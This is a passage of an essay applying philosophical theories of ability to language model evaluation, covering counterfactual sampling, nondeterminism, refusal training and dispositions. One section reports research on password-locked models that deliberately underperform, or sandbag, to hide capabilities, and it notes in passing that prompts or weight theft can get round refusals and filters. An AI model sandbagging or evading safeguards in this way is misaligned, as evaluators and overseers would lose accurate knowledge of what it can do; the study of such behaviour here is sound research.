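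Once a run has taken place, its seed is settled. If the model answered wrongly, an evaluator may wonder whether *this run* would have succeeded with a better prompt. She wants to change the prompt and keep the seed the same. Philosophers call a similar case Morgenbesser's coin, which *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) discusses. You decline to bet that a coin in the air will land heads, and it lands heads. It seems obvious that you would have won if you had accepted the bet. People who think so hold the result of the toss fixed while they change the bet. Michael Slote, who reported the example in 1978, doubted that they are entitled to, since the coin might have landed tails if you had bet.

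For a language model, one can make the luck explicit with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token *i* with probability $p_i$, the program draws a random number $g_i$, the noise, and then chooses

$$\text{the token } i \text{ that maximises } \log p_i + g_i$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which can be sampled by drawing *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking $g = -\log(-\log u)$. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its own probability $p_i$, so the outputs have the same probabilities as in ordinary sampling. The probabilities depend on the prompt but the noise does not, so one can change the prompt and keep the same noise.

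Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and only three tokens are possible. A second prompt adds a reminder that the capital is not the largest city.

| Token | Noise | Probability, first prompt | Total, first prompt | Probability, second prompt | Total, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.80 | **−0.02** |
| Sydney | 0.9 | 0.40 | **−0.02** | 0.15 | −1.00 |
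| Melbourne | −0.3 | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0.05 | −3.30 |

With the first prompt, "Sydney" has the highest total, so the run fails. With the second prompt and the same noise, "Canberra" has the highest total, so the run would have succeeded. A weaker reminder might raise the probability of "Canberra" only to 0.55 and lower that of "Sydney" to 0.35. The totals would then be −0.40 for "Canberra" and −0.15 for "Sydney", so this run would still fail even though the weaker reminder improves the success rate.

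Usually nobody has recorded the noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed how to reconstruct noise that could have produced a finished text. At each position, the token that appeared must have had the highest total of score and noise. Their method draws a value for that total, draws lower totals for the other tokens, and subtracts the model's scores to get the noise. Running a changed model with this noise gives a text that it might have produced in place of the original.

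In the Australian example, if we know only that the first prompt produced "Sydney", the probability that the same run would have produced "Canberra" with the second prompt is 0.62. For a fresh run with the second prompt, the probability of "Canberra" is 0.80. The probability is lower for the failed run because its failure is evidence that the noise favoured "Sydney".

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study how altering a model changes the text it produces. They edited the weights of GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed the museum in Paris, and generated the counterfactual version of each. The location changed to Rome in 54.6 per cent of them and stayed Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founding in Paris in 1308 by a Bernard le Gendre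 became its founding in Rome in 1108 by a Pope Hadrian. Even on unrelated text, where they had expected little change, the edited models' counterfactuals differed from the originals by about 10 to 15 per cent on a measure of how many edits separate two strings.

These experiments show why "the same luck" means less in a long text. The two texts diverge after their first difference, so the noise that helped produce a correct digit at the twelfth position in one may affect a word in the middle of a remark about something else in the other.

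### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

Gumbel noise is one way to turn probabilities into a choice. Another is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and as long as that token's probability, and choose the token whose segment contains a single random number. Both methods give every token the same probability with every prompt, so we couldn't distinguish them by comparing success rates, however many runs we did. But they can still imply different answers about what the model would have done on a particular run.

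If the tokens for the same two prompts are laid out in the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, "Sydney" covers 0.5 to 0.9 with the first prompt, and "Canberra" extends to 0.8 with the second. Given that the run produced "Sydney", the probability that it would have produced "Canberra" with the second prompt is therefore 0.3 out of 0.4, or 0.75. If Melbourne comes before Sydney, the same calculation gives 0.50. With Gumbel noise it was 0.62. The order is arbitrary and has no effect on how often the model gets the answer right.

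Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of Gumbel noise needs defending for this reason. They defend it partly by arguing that it satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability. Roughly, a changed prompt may replace the original token with another only if it raises the other token's probability by more. They also prove that Gumbel noise is the only kind that works if choices come from adding independent noise from a single distribution to fixed scores, as a classic theory of human choice assumes. But they grant that other methods are also stable and may yield different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) produces the same kind of counterfactual by making the sampler itself use Gumbel noise and reusing the stored values after the prompt changes, so there is no need to guess the noise.

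An evaluator who has the seed and the exact sampling program can check the claim "this run would have succeeded with the other prompt" by rerunning the model with that prompt. Without them, her answer depends partly on a noise model that she chose and that more data about success rates could not confirm. Such claims may matter after an accident, when someone asks whether a warning in the prompt would have prevented it. But they are a poor basis for claims about ability, because whether a model can name the capital of Australia should not depend on the order in which the sampling program lists the vocabulary.

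### Temperature zero

An evaluator can also remove the sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the program takes the highest-scoring token at every step. If the computation is exact, each prompt has one output, the success rate is 0 or 1, and Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories agree on whether the model would succeed.

If a model fails a task once at temperature zero, another 127 runs will produce the same failure. They are not new trials, so the upper limit of 2.3 per cent, which assumed independent runs, doesn't apply. Austin's "further experiments" on exactly the same putt would be pointless here. To learn more, the evaluator has to change something, such as the temperature, the wording or the query.

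At a temperature of zero, a small difference between two models can also look like the difference between having an ability and lacking it. Suppose the answer is a single token, and one model gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. It succeeds 45 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and never at zero. A second model with the two probabilities reversed succeeds 55 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and always at zero.

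People who send the same prompt to a commercial service often get different outputs, even at temperature zero. The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) disputes a common explanation, that outputs vary because the many cores of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a processor gave exactly the same result every time.

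The company traced the variation mainly to batching. A server handles many users' requests together, and the batch size affects how the program groups its additions, and so how it rounds. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. So even if the server is deterministic given everybody's requests, the result varies unpredictably for any one user.

Engineers can prevent this. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affects the result, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building that work into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem, and also describes a later project, LLM-42, which checks outputs and redoes them where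 necessary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that storing numbers more precisely, in 32 bits instead of 16, largely removes the variation but doubles the memory each number takes up.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, gave four models the same exam questions in batches of different sizes and compared the probability of each token up to the point where the outputs diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. At temperature zero, a shift changes the output only when two leading tokens are almost tied. So if 5 runs in 100 come out differently, an evaluator has learned that there was a near tie somewhere and how often the server's workload changed the result, but not that the model itself has a success rate of 5 or 95 per cent.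 At higher temperatures, these shifts make the success rate depend slightly on the hardware and its workload as well as on the prompt and settings.

Even with exact arithmetic, an agent may act differently from one run to the next because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, no seed can keep a web page or a database entry from changing. A customer-service agent running at temperature zero may approve a refund on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday because someone has updated the customer's record. So we can't say whether the agent would succeed without specifying what the record contains.

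## Being unable to try, and prompts that would make a model try

Every run discussed so far counted as an attempt. But language models sometimes refuse tasks, and people sometimes cannot bring themselves to do things they would find easy if they tried. These cases are possible counterexamples to the sufficiency claim.

### Lehrer's red sugar balls

The philosopher Keith Lehrer gave the best-known example in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. His arm works, and he would take a red ball if he chose to, so the conditional is true of him. But he cannot choose to, so he is unable to take one.

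To decide whether the conditional is true, we look at the closest worlds in which Lehrer chooses a red ball. In those worlds his aversion has weakened, at least for a moment, and nothing else prevents him from taking the ball. So the conditional tests whether he is physically able to take it, but not whether he can overcome his aversion, because we have already imagined that he has. A locked door doesn't cause this problem for the analysis, because someone can try to open it and fail.

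Roderick Chisholm had raised the objection earlier, in a 1964 commentary on Austin's lecture, and he later corrected his statement of it. Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, applies the corrected version to Lehrer's example:

1. If Lehrer had chosen to take a red ball, he would have taken one.
2. If Lehrer had not chosen to take a red ball, he would not have taken one.
3. Lehrer could not have chosen to take a red ball.
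4. Therefore, Lehrer could not have taken a red ball.

Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, because Lehrer could take a ball only by choosing to, and he could not choose to. Line 1 isn't needed for that inference, but it can be true together with lines 2 and 3, so the conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability. A defender who gave up the necessity claim because of Austin's putt therefore can't fall back on the sufficiency claim.

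Lehrer's example also doesn't depend on any assumption about determinism. Some critics argue that if earlier events determine everything we do, then nobody can do anything except what they actually do, although many of the conditionals would still be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that argument won't persuade defenders of the analysis, who typically adopted it because they think ability and determinism are compatible. Lehrer's example is harder for them to dismiss, since hardly anyone denies that a phobia can stop people doing things.

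Bruce Aune (1967) objected to the step to line 4. He granted that whatever requires something impossible is also impossible, but he argued that "could not" has several senses, some of which are compatible with freedom. Suppose a woman decides to work for another hour, and her decision is enough to make her do it. Given the decision, she could not have done anything else with the hour, but this does not make her less free. Kittle replies that her decision was under her control, whereas the inability Lehrer describes affects the choice itself.

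Similarly, once a language model has produced the first few words of an apology, a refusal may be nearly certain. This doesn't show that the model could not have attempted the task, because another run with the same prompt might have begun differently. A model that would begin with an apology in response to any prompt is much closer to Lehrer's example.

### Replies to Lehrer

The obvious repair is to add that S can try, so that S can do X if and only if S can try to do X and would do X if S tried. This gives the right result that Lehrer can't take the ball, because he can't try to, but it uses "can" to explain "can". A defender may say that the added "can" has a different sense. Kittle credits Peter van Inwagen with showing why this is hard to carry through. If someone could be able to try in the new sense but not in the ordinary sense, Lehrer's example comes back. If being able to try in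 the new sense guarantees being able to try in the ordinary sense, then an explanation of the new sense already explains ability, and it can be applied directly to taking the ball without a conditional.

Donald Davidson concluded that the "if" clause must not contain a verb of action, or any verb for which the question "Can someone do it?" makes sense. He proposed instead that a person can do something intentionally if she does it whenever she has desires and beliefs that give her reason to. It sounds odd to ask whether someone can want a sugar ball, so the question that undermined the earlier version seems not to arise. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Lehrer's problem never depended on a verb of action. Lehrer would take a red ball if he desired one, but his aversion prevents him from having that desire.

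Van Inwagen found a further problem with analyzing ability in terms of wanting. A man in a coma cannot get out of bed, but he would get up if he wanted to, because he would have to be conscious to want anything. Van Inwagen therefore required that wanting not by itself guarantee some advantage the man actually lacks, such as being awake. Kittle thinks this version still fails because "want" is ambiguous. In the ordinary sense, people often don't do what they want. Kittle would like to eat fudge every day but doesn't, because it is unhealthy, and the analysis would imply that he cannot eat fudge. Philosophers also use "want" for what a person wants all things considered. In that sense, nobody does anything intentionally without wanting to, so someone who cannot want to take a red ball cannot take one, and Lehrer's objection applies again.

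Christopher Peacocke kept the conditional and added a second requirement, that the possibility of S's trying must be a close one. Roughly, a possibility is distant if we can reasonably rely on its not happening. The possibility of toxic fumes getting into a railway carriage is distant if the carriage has good insulation, but close if only a lucky arrangement of luggage is blocking them. Lehrer's taking a red ball is a distant possibility, so Peacocke's account gives the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which the aversion is an unpredictable, passing mood. While the mood lasts, the person is as unable to take a red ball as Lehrer is, but the possibility of her trying is close because the mood might lift at any moment.

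Peacocke's requirement also seems to exclude too much. We can reasonably rely on an honest cashier not to empty the till, but she is able to. She is just unwilling, and one might wonder whether the same is true of Lehrer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rogers Albritton's work (1985) suggests a strategy like this. The strategy is to distinguish psychological from non-psychological ability and defend the conditional analysis only for the non-psychological kind, which Lehrer has. But our ordinary notion of ability includes both. A man who cannot make himself board an aeroplane is right to say that he can't fly to his daughter's wedding, even if seats are available.

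The cashier and Lehrer do seem to differ, though, and not just in how likely they are to act. The cashier would empty the till if a robber threatened a customer. Lehrer, as he describes himself, would not touch a red ball for any reason anyone could give him. If that is the difference between being unwilling and being unable, then to classify a model that refuses we need to know what it would do with other prompts. (Philosophers who treat abilities as dispositions, such as Michael Fara, have their own answer to Lehrer.)

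### A model that never attempts the task

To make models refuse harmful requests, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model's weights so that it is more likely to produce outputs people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training normally leaves the underlying ability intact and changes only how often the model tries. They point out that it changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and that the usual algorithms penalise large shifts in the model's output probabilities. A small amount of further training undoes the effect, and some prompts get round the refusals.

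They then imagine that the training works perfectly, so that no prompt would make the model try to produce hate speech. They think we would then want to say that the training had removed the ability. But "if the model tried to produce hate speech, it would" might still be true, as in Lehrer's example. They suggest that their theory could borrow a repair that asks whether the model has some other action available that would result in its producing hate speech.

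They also doubt that the conditional has a definite truth value in this case, and sampling shows why. An unlikely sequence of sampled tokens could start the model on an attempt, but it might then either carry on competently or break off after a sentence to apologise. We could instead imagine the model with the weights it had before refusal training, in which case it would very likely succeed. Neither the unlikely sample nor the change of weights is obviously the smaller departure from the actual world. This hardly matters in Lehrer's case, since we know what his arm would do however he came to make the choice.

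It helps to separate two probabilities. For a given prompt, let *a* be the probability that a run is an attempt, and *c* the probability that an attempt succeeds. If only attempts can succeed, then

$$\text{success rate} = a \times c$$

Suppose a model refuses 40 per cent of the time and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. On the conditional analysis only *c* matters, so the model gets credit for 90 per cent, which is sensible because the refusals are not failures at the task. Now suppose that *a* is one in a billion for every prompt. The model still gets credit for 90 per cent, although its success rate is nine in ten billion and an evaluator would need about a billion runs to see one attempt. So it is reasonable to ignore occasional refusals, but not when the model would almost always refuse, whatever the prompt.

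### Reachable attempts

The difference between the two models can be put formally. For a query *q*, let *P* be the set of permitted prompts that carry it, and let *a(p)* be the probability that a run with the prompt *p* is an attempt. An attempt is reachable if

$$\max_{p \in P} a(p) \geq \delta$$

where *δ* is a threshold such as 0.5. Replacing *a(p)* with the success rate for each prompt gives a definition of reachable success. The idea comes from control theory, which studies how far someone can steer a system by choosing its inputs. Bhargava and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models by treating the prompt as the input.

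*P* has to exclude some prompts. If a prompt could contain the finished text and ask the model to copy it, the model could succeed at almost any writing task. The maximum prompt length also matters, because a longer prompt can contain more help.

The threshold allows for models that are neither able nor unable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds to sort queries by a model's probability of solving them. Below a tiny value *ε*, a query is practically impossible for the model, and above *δ* the model can solve it reliably. In between, success varies considerably from run to run. If we apply the same scheme to a model's probability of trying under the best permitted prompt, the model that Harding and Sharadin imagine falls below *ε*.

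Reachability lets us say that a model can try without using the word "can". We could then say that a model can do a task if an attempt is reachable and would probably succeed. But Van Inwagen's dilemma still applies. If reachability explains a model's ability to attempt a task, we may as well drop the conditional and say that the model can do the task if success is reachable. The conditional might still be useful for excluding prompts that produce the right output without the model doing the task.

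### Models that need a password

In the cases so far, a model that does not attempt a task openly refuses. A model might instead hide a capability by answering badly, and an evaluator may not realize it could do better. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models on purpose, since they knew of only a few natural examples. They wanted to find out when further training brings out a capability that prompting has missed.

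The researchers trained each model on prompts with a password at both ends, paired with replies from a strong model, and on prompts without the password, paired with replies from a much weaker one. The finished model therefore performed well with the password and poorly without it. For programming, the locked model was a DeepSeek model with about seven billion weights, and it imitated the poor answers of Pythia, a model with about one billion.

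The main tests used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code for the model to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice exam questions. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock each model without the password, mostly by training it further on good answers.

For tasks that needed long answers, training on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred good answers, probably because a single letter gives a model less to learn from than a whole solution. Training on good answers to one easily recognised group of problems also unlocked performance on the other groups, and training sometimes unlocked capabilities hidden behind different passwords. When the example answers came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but did not match its own performance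 with the password. When the researchers had no good answers but could tell good outputs from bad, reinforcement learning still often recovered most of the performance, as long as the model's initial answers were not too poor.

Criticism of faulty code was an exception, because the locked models never matched their performance with the password after training on model critiques. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden capabilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task. These were small models whose makers had hidden the capabilities deliberately, so the results provide little evidence about how easily training would uncover abilities that a far more capable model withheld.

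Without the password, a locked model answers the question and gets it wrong. Greenblatt and colleagues ensured this by first training the weak model to imitate the strong one, because the weak model often made no meaningful attempt at the task on its own. If the wrong answers count as attempts, then the locked model tries and fails at something it can do, which makes it a counterexample to the necessity claim, like Austin's golfer. But someone might say that a model imitating a worse model isn't really trying, and that the password makes it try. A tennis player who loses on purpose also hits the ball into the net without trying to win the point. Evaluators borrowed the word "sandbagging" from sport for this kind of deliberate underperformance. We can't tell from a single output which description is right, since Pythia might produce the same wrong answer when it is doing the best it can.

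Greenblatt and colleagues define capabilities without using the word "try". A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability. In a test of whether a model can translate French words, a prompt asking it to answer like a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from someone who does not know a prompt that elicits it. By these definitions, a locked model possesses the mathematical capability that its password unlocks, because the password does not supply any mathematics.

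Definitions that average over prompts give a different answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average performance, over a range of queries and prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. Suppose a locked model succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the password, which is its best prompt, and 5 per cent of the time without it. If one prompt in a thousand contains the password, the model's average is 5.1 per cent. That average fairly summarises what ordinary users will see, but it would badly mislead anyone worried about a person who knows the password.

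### No prompt, an unknown prompt, an unused prompt

A model may never attempt a task for several different reasons, and Lehrer's example is a guide to only some of them.

The closest match to Lehrer's case is a model that is unlikely to try under any permitted prompt. Like Lehrer, it would not act whatever anyone offered it, and the obstacle is internal. If Lehrer cannot take a red ball, it is hard to see why we should say that this model can produce hate speech, even if the conditional turns out to be true of it.

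Suppose instead that a prompt would make the model try, but nobody could feasibly find it. A password of five tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, is one of about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. Testing them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years, though a person with access to the weights might find a shortcut. Lehrer's example is a poor guide to this case because nothing in it corresponds to the password. We would have to imagine that a certain word would lift the aversion at once and that nobody knows the word.

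The burglar who does not know the combination of the safe is a better comparison. Like him, a user without the password cannot pick out the right input, so she cannot get the answers out of the model. But this inability is the user's, and it ends when someone tells her the password, while the model's weights stay the same. It seems better to say that the model can do the task and that most people cannot make it do so. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish what a model can do from what its users can do with it.

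Finally, a prompt may be easy to find but never used. For example, a model may never receive a Finnish letter, though it would translate one if someone pasted it in. This is the everyday case of the woman who stays in her chair but could stand up if she tried. It poses no difficulty for either the conditional analysis or a definition in terms of reachability.

In practice, an evaluator can't easily distinguish a model that no prompt would get to try from one that would try if given a secret password, since both fail every test she thinks of. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because an undiscovered prompt might elicit it. They also note that researchers regularly find new ways around refusals, so the capabilities that today's prompts can elicit are only a lower limit on what a model can do.

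Further training gives the evaluator another kind of evidence, but it is hard to interpret. If training on one good answer is enough to make a model solve hard programming problems, she can be fairly sure that the model did not learn to program from that answer. But Greenblatt and colleagues note that when a model has been trained to refuse, it isn't always clear whether further training reveals a capability the model still had or restores one it had lost. This doubt doesn't arise for the password-locked models, because their makers knew which capabilities they had hidden.

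Even when training clearly uncovers something that was already there, the original model may not have been able to do the task. Training changes the weights, and Harding and Sharadin count the result as a different model, though they accept that success after a small amount of training is indirect evidence about the original. If a week of therapy cured Lehrer's aversion, we could infer from the speed of the cure that his arm had been fine all along, but he still could not have taken a red ball the week before.

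Someone with access to a model's workings can also steer it, which means altering its internal numbers while it runs, without changing the weights. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability *latent* if either prompting or steering can elicit it, and *absent* if the model would need explicit training to acquire it.

But steering can put a model into states that no prompt produces. Suppose that at one point in its calculation a model represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits. The list can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are only about 2⁶²⁴⁴⁰ prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, so no prompt of that length can produce the vast majority of those values. Most of them probably lead to gibberish, and others may lead to text that some prompt would also produce. Still, a model might attempt a harmful task only when someone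 steers it into such a state. An attempt would then be latent, as *The Master Key Hypothesis* uses the word, but not reachable. Whether that should worry a developer depends largely on who has access to the weights. People who can only send prompts cannot steer the model, but anyone who can download it can steer it or train it further.

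## The new dispositionalism and trained neural networks

Austin's putt and Lehrer's sugar balls convinced many philosophers that the conditional analysis is false. A few have since tried to save its central idea, because a similar analysis fails even for properties that have nothing to do with trying, such as fragility. A plausible analysis is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. But a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, even though it would not break if someone struck it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition, because it prevents the breaking without changing whatever makes the glass fragile. The problem lies in using a simple conditional to define fragility.

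The new dispositionalists, chiefly Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, think the conditional analysis of ability failed because an ability to do X is a disposition to do X when one tries to, and dispositions are not equivalent to simple conditionals. All three were interested in responsibility and free will. In *Rational Capacities* (2003), Smith wanted to explain the difference between failing to use a rational capacity and not having it, because we hold people responsible only for failing to use capacities they have.

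### Fara's and Vihvelin's formulas

Fara's simpler formula, from 2008, is that S has the ability to do X in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to do X when S tries, in C, to do X. The formula doesn't define dispositions, so it leaves the case of the packed glass to a general theory of dispositions.

The formula handles interference easily. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter describes Austin's golfer as missing because a sudden gust carries the ball off. In that case the gust masks the golfer's ability, as packing masks a glass's fragility. Austin himself thought a golfer could miss for no reason. But one unexplained miss doesn't show that the golfer lacks the disposition, since even an unpacked glass may survive a knock on an unusually strong spot.

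Vihvelin's 2004 formula keeps a conditional but adds to it, adapting David Lewis's analysis of dispositions. It relies on intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings. On this formula, S has the ability at a time *t* to do X if and only if S has some intrinsic property B at *t* such that, if S tried to do X at *t* and kept B for long enough afterwards, S's trying and S's having B would together cause S to do X, and no other intrinsic property of S would have to contribute.

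S must already have B, because otherwise trying could supply what S lacks. The man in a coma would be awake if he tried to get up, but he isn't awake now. S must also keep B, because trying could destroy what S has. Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* uses a case of this kind against Vihvelin. The nerves to Sam's right arm are connected but loose, and if he tried to raise the arm today, the nerves would disconnect and the arm would not move. Yet if he tried and the nerves stayed connected, he would raise it. Vihvelin's formula therefore seems to imply that Sam can raise his arm, which Clarke thinks is wrong.

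In 2013 Vihvelin revised the formula so that S need only succeed in a suitable proportion of test cases, situations where S has what the task requires and nothing interferes. This allows for chance failures. Clarke objects that we can't pick out what would interfere with an ability unless we already understand the ability, so the formula doesn't explain ability in other terms.

The revised formula covers only some of what Vihvelin calls *narrow* abilities, which depend on the agent's intrinsic properties alone. A *wide* ability also requires suitable surroundings. A guitarist whose guitar is locked away keeps her narrow ability to play but loses the wide one. If she falls asleep, she loses the narrow ability too, though she still knows how to play.

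### Lehrer again

It is not obvious that treating abilities as dispositions helps with Lehrer, who would take a red sugar ball if he tried but cannot try, but Fara argued that it does. In his view, nothing is disposed to respond to a condition it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall so that nobody can drop it is no more disposed to bounce when dropped than to melt when dropped. Lehrer cannot try to take a sugar ball, so he has no disposition to take one when he tries, and therefore no ability to take one.

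Clarke replied in 2009 that this would make a rubber ball's bounciness depend on a nail. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, agree, and the example of the packed glass supports them. Fara's principle would imply that a glass in a box so strong that nothing could strike it was no longer disposed to break when struck, but the example was meant to show that packing doesn't change a glass's fragility.

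Vihvelin answers that Lehrer has the ability to take a sugar ball as a result of choosing to, but lacks the ability to choose to for reasons. Clarke notes that this fits badly with Vihvelin's own description of narrow abilities, which include the psychological capacity to use one's skills. He adds the case of a medieval knight who has no idea what an iPhone is. Nothing else stops the knight, so he may well satisfy the formula, yet he seems unable to look for one.

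Vihvelin also allows that an ability may be a bundle of several dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions and to reason about what to do. Someone who cannot try might lack part of the bundle. Vetter and Jaster think the problem remains. They imagine a woman, Betty, whose coma stops her from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one mental state to the next. She keeps all the dispositions in the bundle, since each is only a disposition to respond when triggered. But in a good sense she cannot add 279 and 315 in her head. Vetter and Jaster conclude that an ability, unlike a disposition, requires the agent to be able to start the action.

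A defender cannot easily meet this demand by applying the formula to trying itself. The ability to try to do X would then be the disposition to try to do X when one tries to try to do X, which explains nothing. Clarke and Reed, in *Free Will and Agential Powers*, note that Fara acknowledged offering no account of the ability to try. Clarke sees a way to avoid a regress. People often acquire an intention without doing anything to form it, as when someone arrives at her office and intends to open the door without having decided to. If trying begins with such an intention, a disposition to try need not be an ability to act, and it can be triggered without further trying. The theory would then have to describe two dispositions, one to try and one to succeed when one tries.

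### Abilities exercised without trying

Vetter also objects that people use many abilities without trying to. Someone scratches her nose while thinking about something else. A cyclist who nearly falls on a wet road keeps her balance with a series of small movements that she has no time to intend. She may even be unable to make one of those movements on purpose in isolation. A poet may try for days to write and get nowhere, and then a poem comes to her while she is washing up. If that happens to every good poet, it would be absurd to say that none of them can write poems.

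Fara had a broad notion of trying that might cover the poet. He observed that nobody falls asleep by willing it, but closing one's eyes and doing long division sometimes works, and he counted this as trying to fall asleep. The poet could likewise try to write a poem by going for a walk. Vetter replies that someone who cannot swim can put herself in good circumstances for swimming by taking lessons, but this doesn't mean she can already swim. We should likewise distinguish a prompt that sets the scene for a translation from one that contains a French dictionary.

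In their joint paper, Vetter and Jaster add a point about reliability. Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he almost always failed when he tried, so it seems wrong to say that he was disposed to do it. Similarly, an attacker may count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, but hardly anyone would say that it is disposed to succeed. If we define ability as a disposition, we have to either accept very weak dispositions or deny that Bolt had the ability.

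### What is up to the agent

Clarke's most general objection is that treating abilities as dispositions leaves out what is up to the agent. When someone strikes a fragile glass, whether it breaks depends on the blow, the glass and perhaps chance, and none of this is up to the glass. Human abilities have triggers inside the agent, such as intentions, but if these abilities otherwise work like fragility, Clarke does not see how it could ever be up to us whether we exercise them. Vihvelin replies that control comes from having the right kinds of dispositions, such as those involved in weighing ends, making plans and criticising one's own motives. Clarke agrees that we have these and a glass does not, but he wants an argument that having them is enough.

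In 2009 he had pressed a narrower version, on which if something would stop me from doing X if I tried, and its presence is not up to me, then it is not up to me whether I use my capacity to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the new dispositionalist could call this a lack of specific ability and claim to be analysing only general ability. That seems a fair answer to the case of the hidden obstacle, but it doesn't show how it could be up to a person whether their disposition is triggered.

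An evaluator testing whether a model can write malware need not settle this, because she needs to know only what the model is disposed to produce in various situations. The objection matters more to anyone who wants to treat AI systems as agents. McGeer and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish object-centred dispositions, such as fragility, from agent-based abilities, which include habits and skills. They call skills "intelligent capacities", following Gilbert Ryle. They argue that a system that follows rules of classical logic has only object-centred dispositions, whereas reinforcement learning can give a system agent-based abilities. These abilities would be of a third, "blended" kind, distinct from human habits and skills, which makes it hard to say what sort of agents such systems are and whether any could be responsible for what they do.

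Language models are hard to place in this scheme, because they learn mostly by predicting text and, in many cases, later by reinforcement learning. Ryle held that earlier performances modify a skilled performance but not a habitual one, so a skilled person keeps learning as she acts. A language model can take account of what it wrote earlier in the same text, but its conversations don't change its weights.

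### Weights as the intrinsic basis

Vihvelin's formula fits models with fixed weights well. Nobody can write down the property B that enables a person to raise her arm, but a developer can copy all of a model's weights. If a model is its weights and architecture, as Harding and Sharadin propose, these are intrinsic to it, and an ordinary run doesn't change them. A model cannot lose its weights by trying, as Sam would lose the connection to his arm, so it automatically meets the requirement that S keep B. A model stored on a disk still has its weights when nobody is running it. It lacks only a computer, as the guitarist lacks her guitar, so it has narrow abilities but not wide ones.

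Developers often put a filter around a model, such as a separate program that blocks any output containing instructions for making a weapon. The filter leaves the weights untouched, so it masks what the model can do. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. They think evaluators should say whether they are testing the model alone or the model with its filter, and that both tests can be worthwhile, since a strong enough shake may break the glass inside its box. Similarly, a user may find a request that the filter misses. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

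Refusal training is different because it changes the weights, so the obstacle is intrinsic to the model, like Lehrer's aversion. Suppose no prompt would make the model attempt some task, but it would succeed if it tried. On Vihvelin's formula, the model has the ability because it has the weights now and would keep them, whereas on Fara's principle it lacks the ability because it cannot try. The dispute over Lehrer therefore carries over to the model unchanged, and knowing every weight does not help to settle it.

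Masks are also harder to recognise in a prompt than in a box. In one of Lia and Dipta's tasks, a friend's message led an agent to set the wrong password, and we could say that the message masked the agent's ability to set the right one. If a model fails a confusingly worded exam question, the wording may have masked its ability to answer, or the model may be unable to follow complicated sentences. Clarke's complaint about test cases applies here. Without an independent way to tell interference from difficulty, an evaluator can defend any claim that a model can do something by calling each obstacle a mask.

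### Which weights, and what counts as trying

Vihvelin's formula requires only that some property B exist, and a model's complete set of weights would qualify. But then adding numbers and translating Finnish would have the same basis, and we would learn nothing about either ability by identifying it. The ability to add also cannot be a particular set of weights, since models with quite different weights can add. Clarke points out that Vihvelin leaves room for another view, on which a disposition is the property of having *some* property that plays the relevant causal role. On that view, two models share an ability if each has weights that play that role, however much the weights differ.

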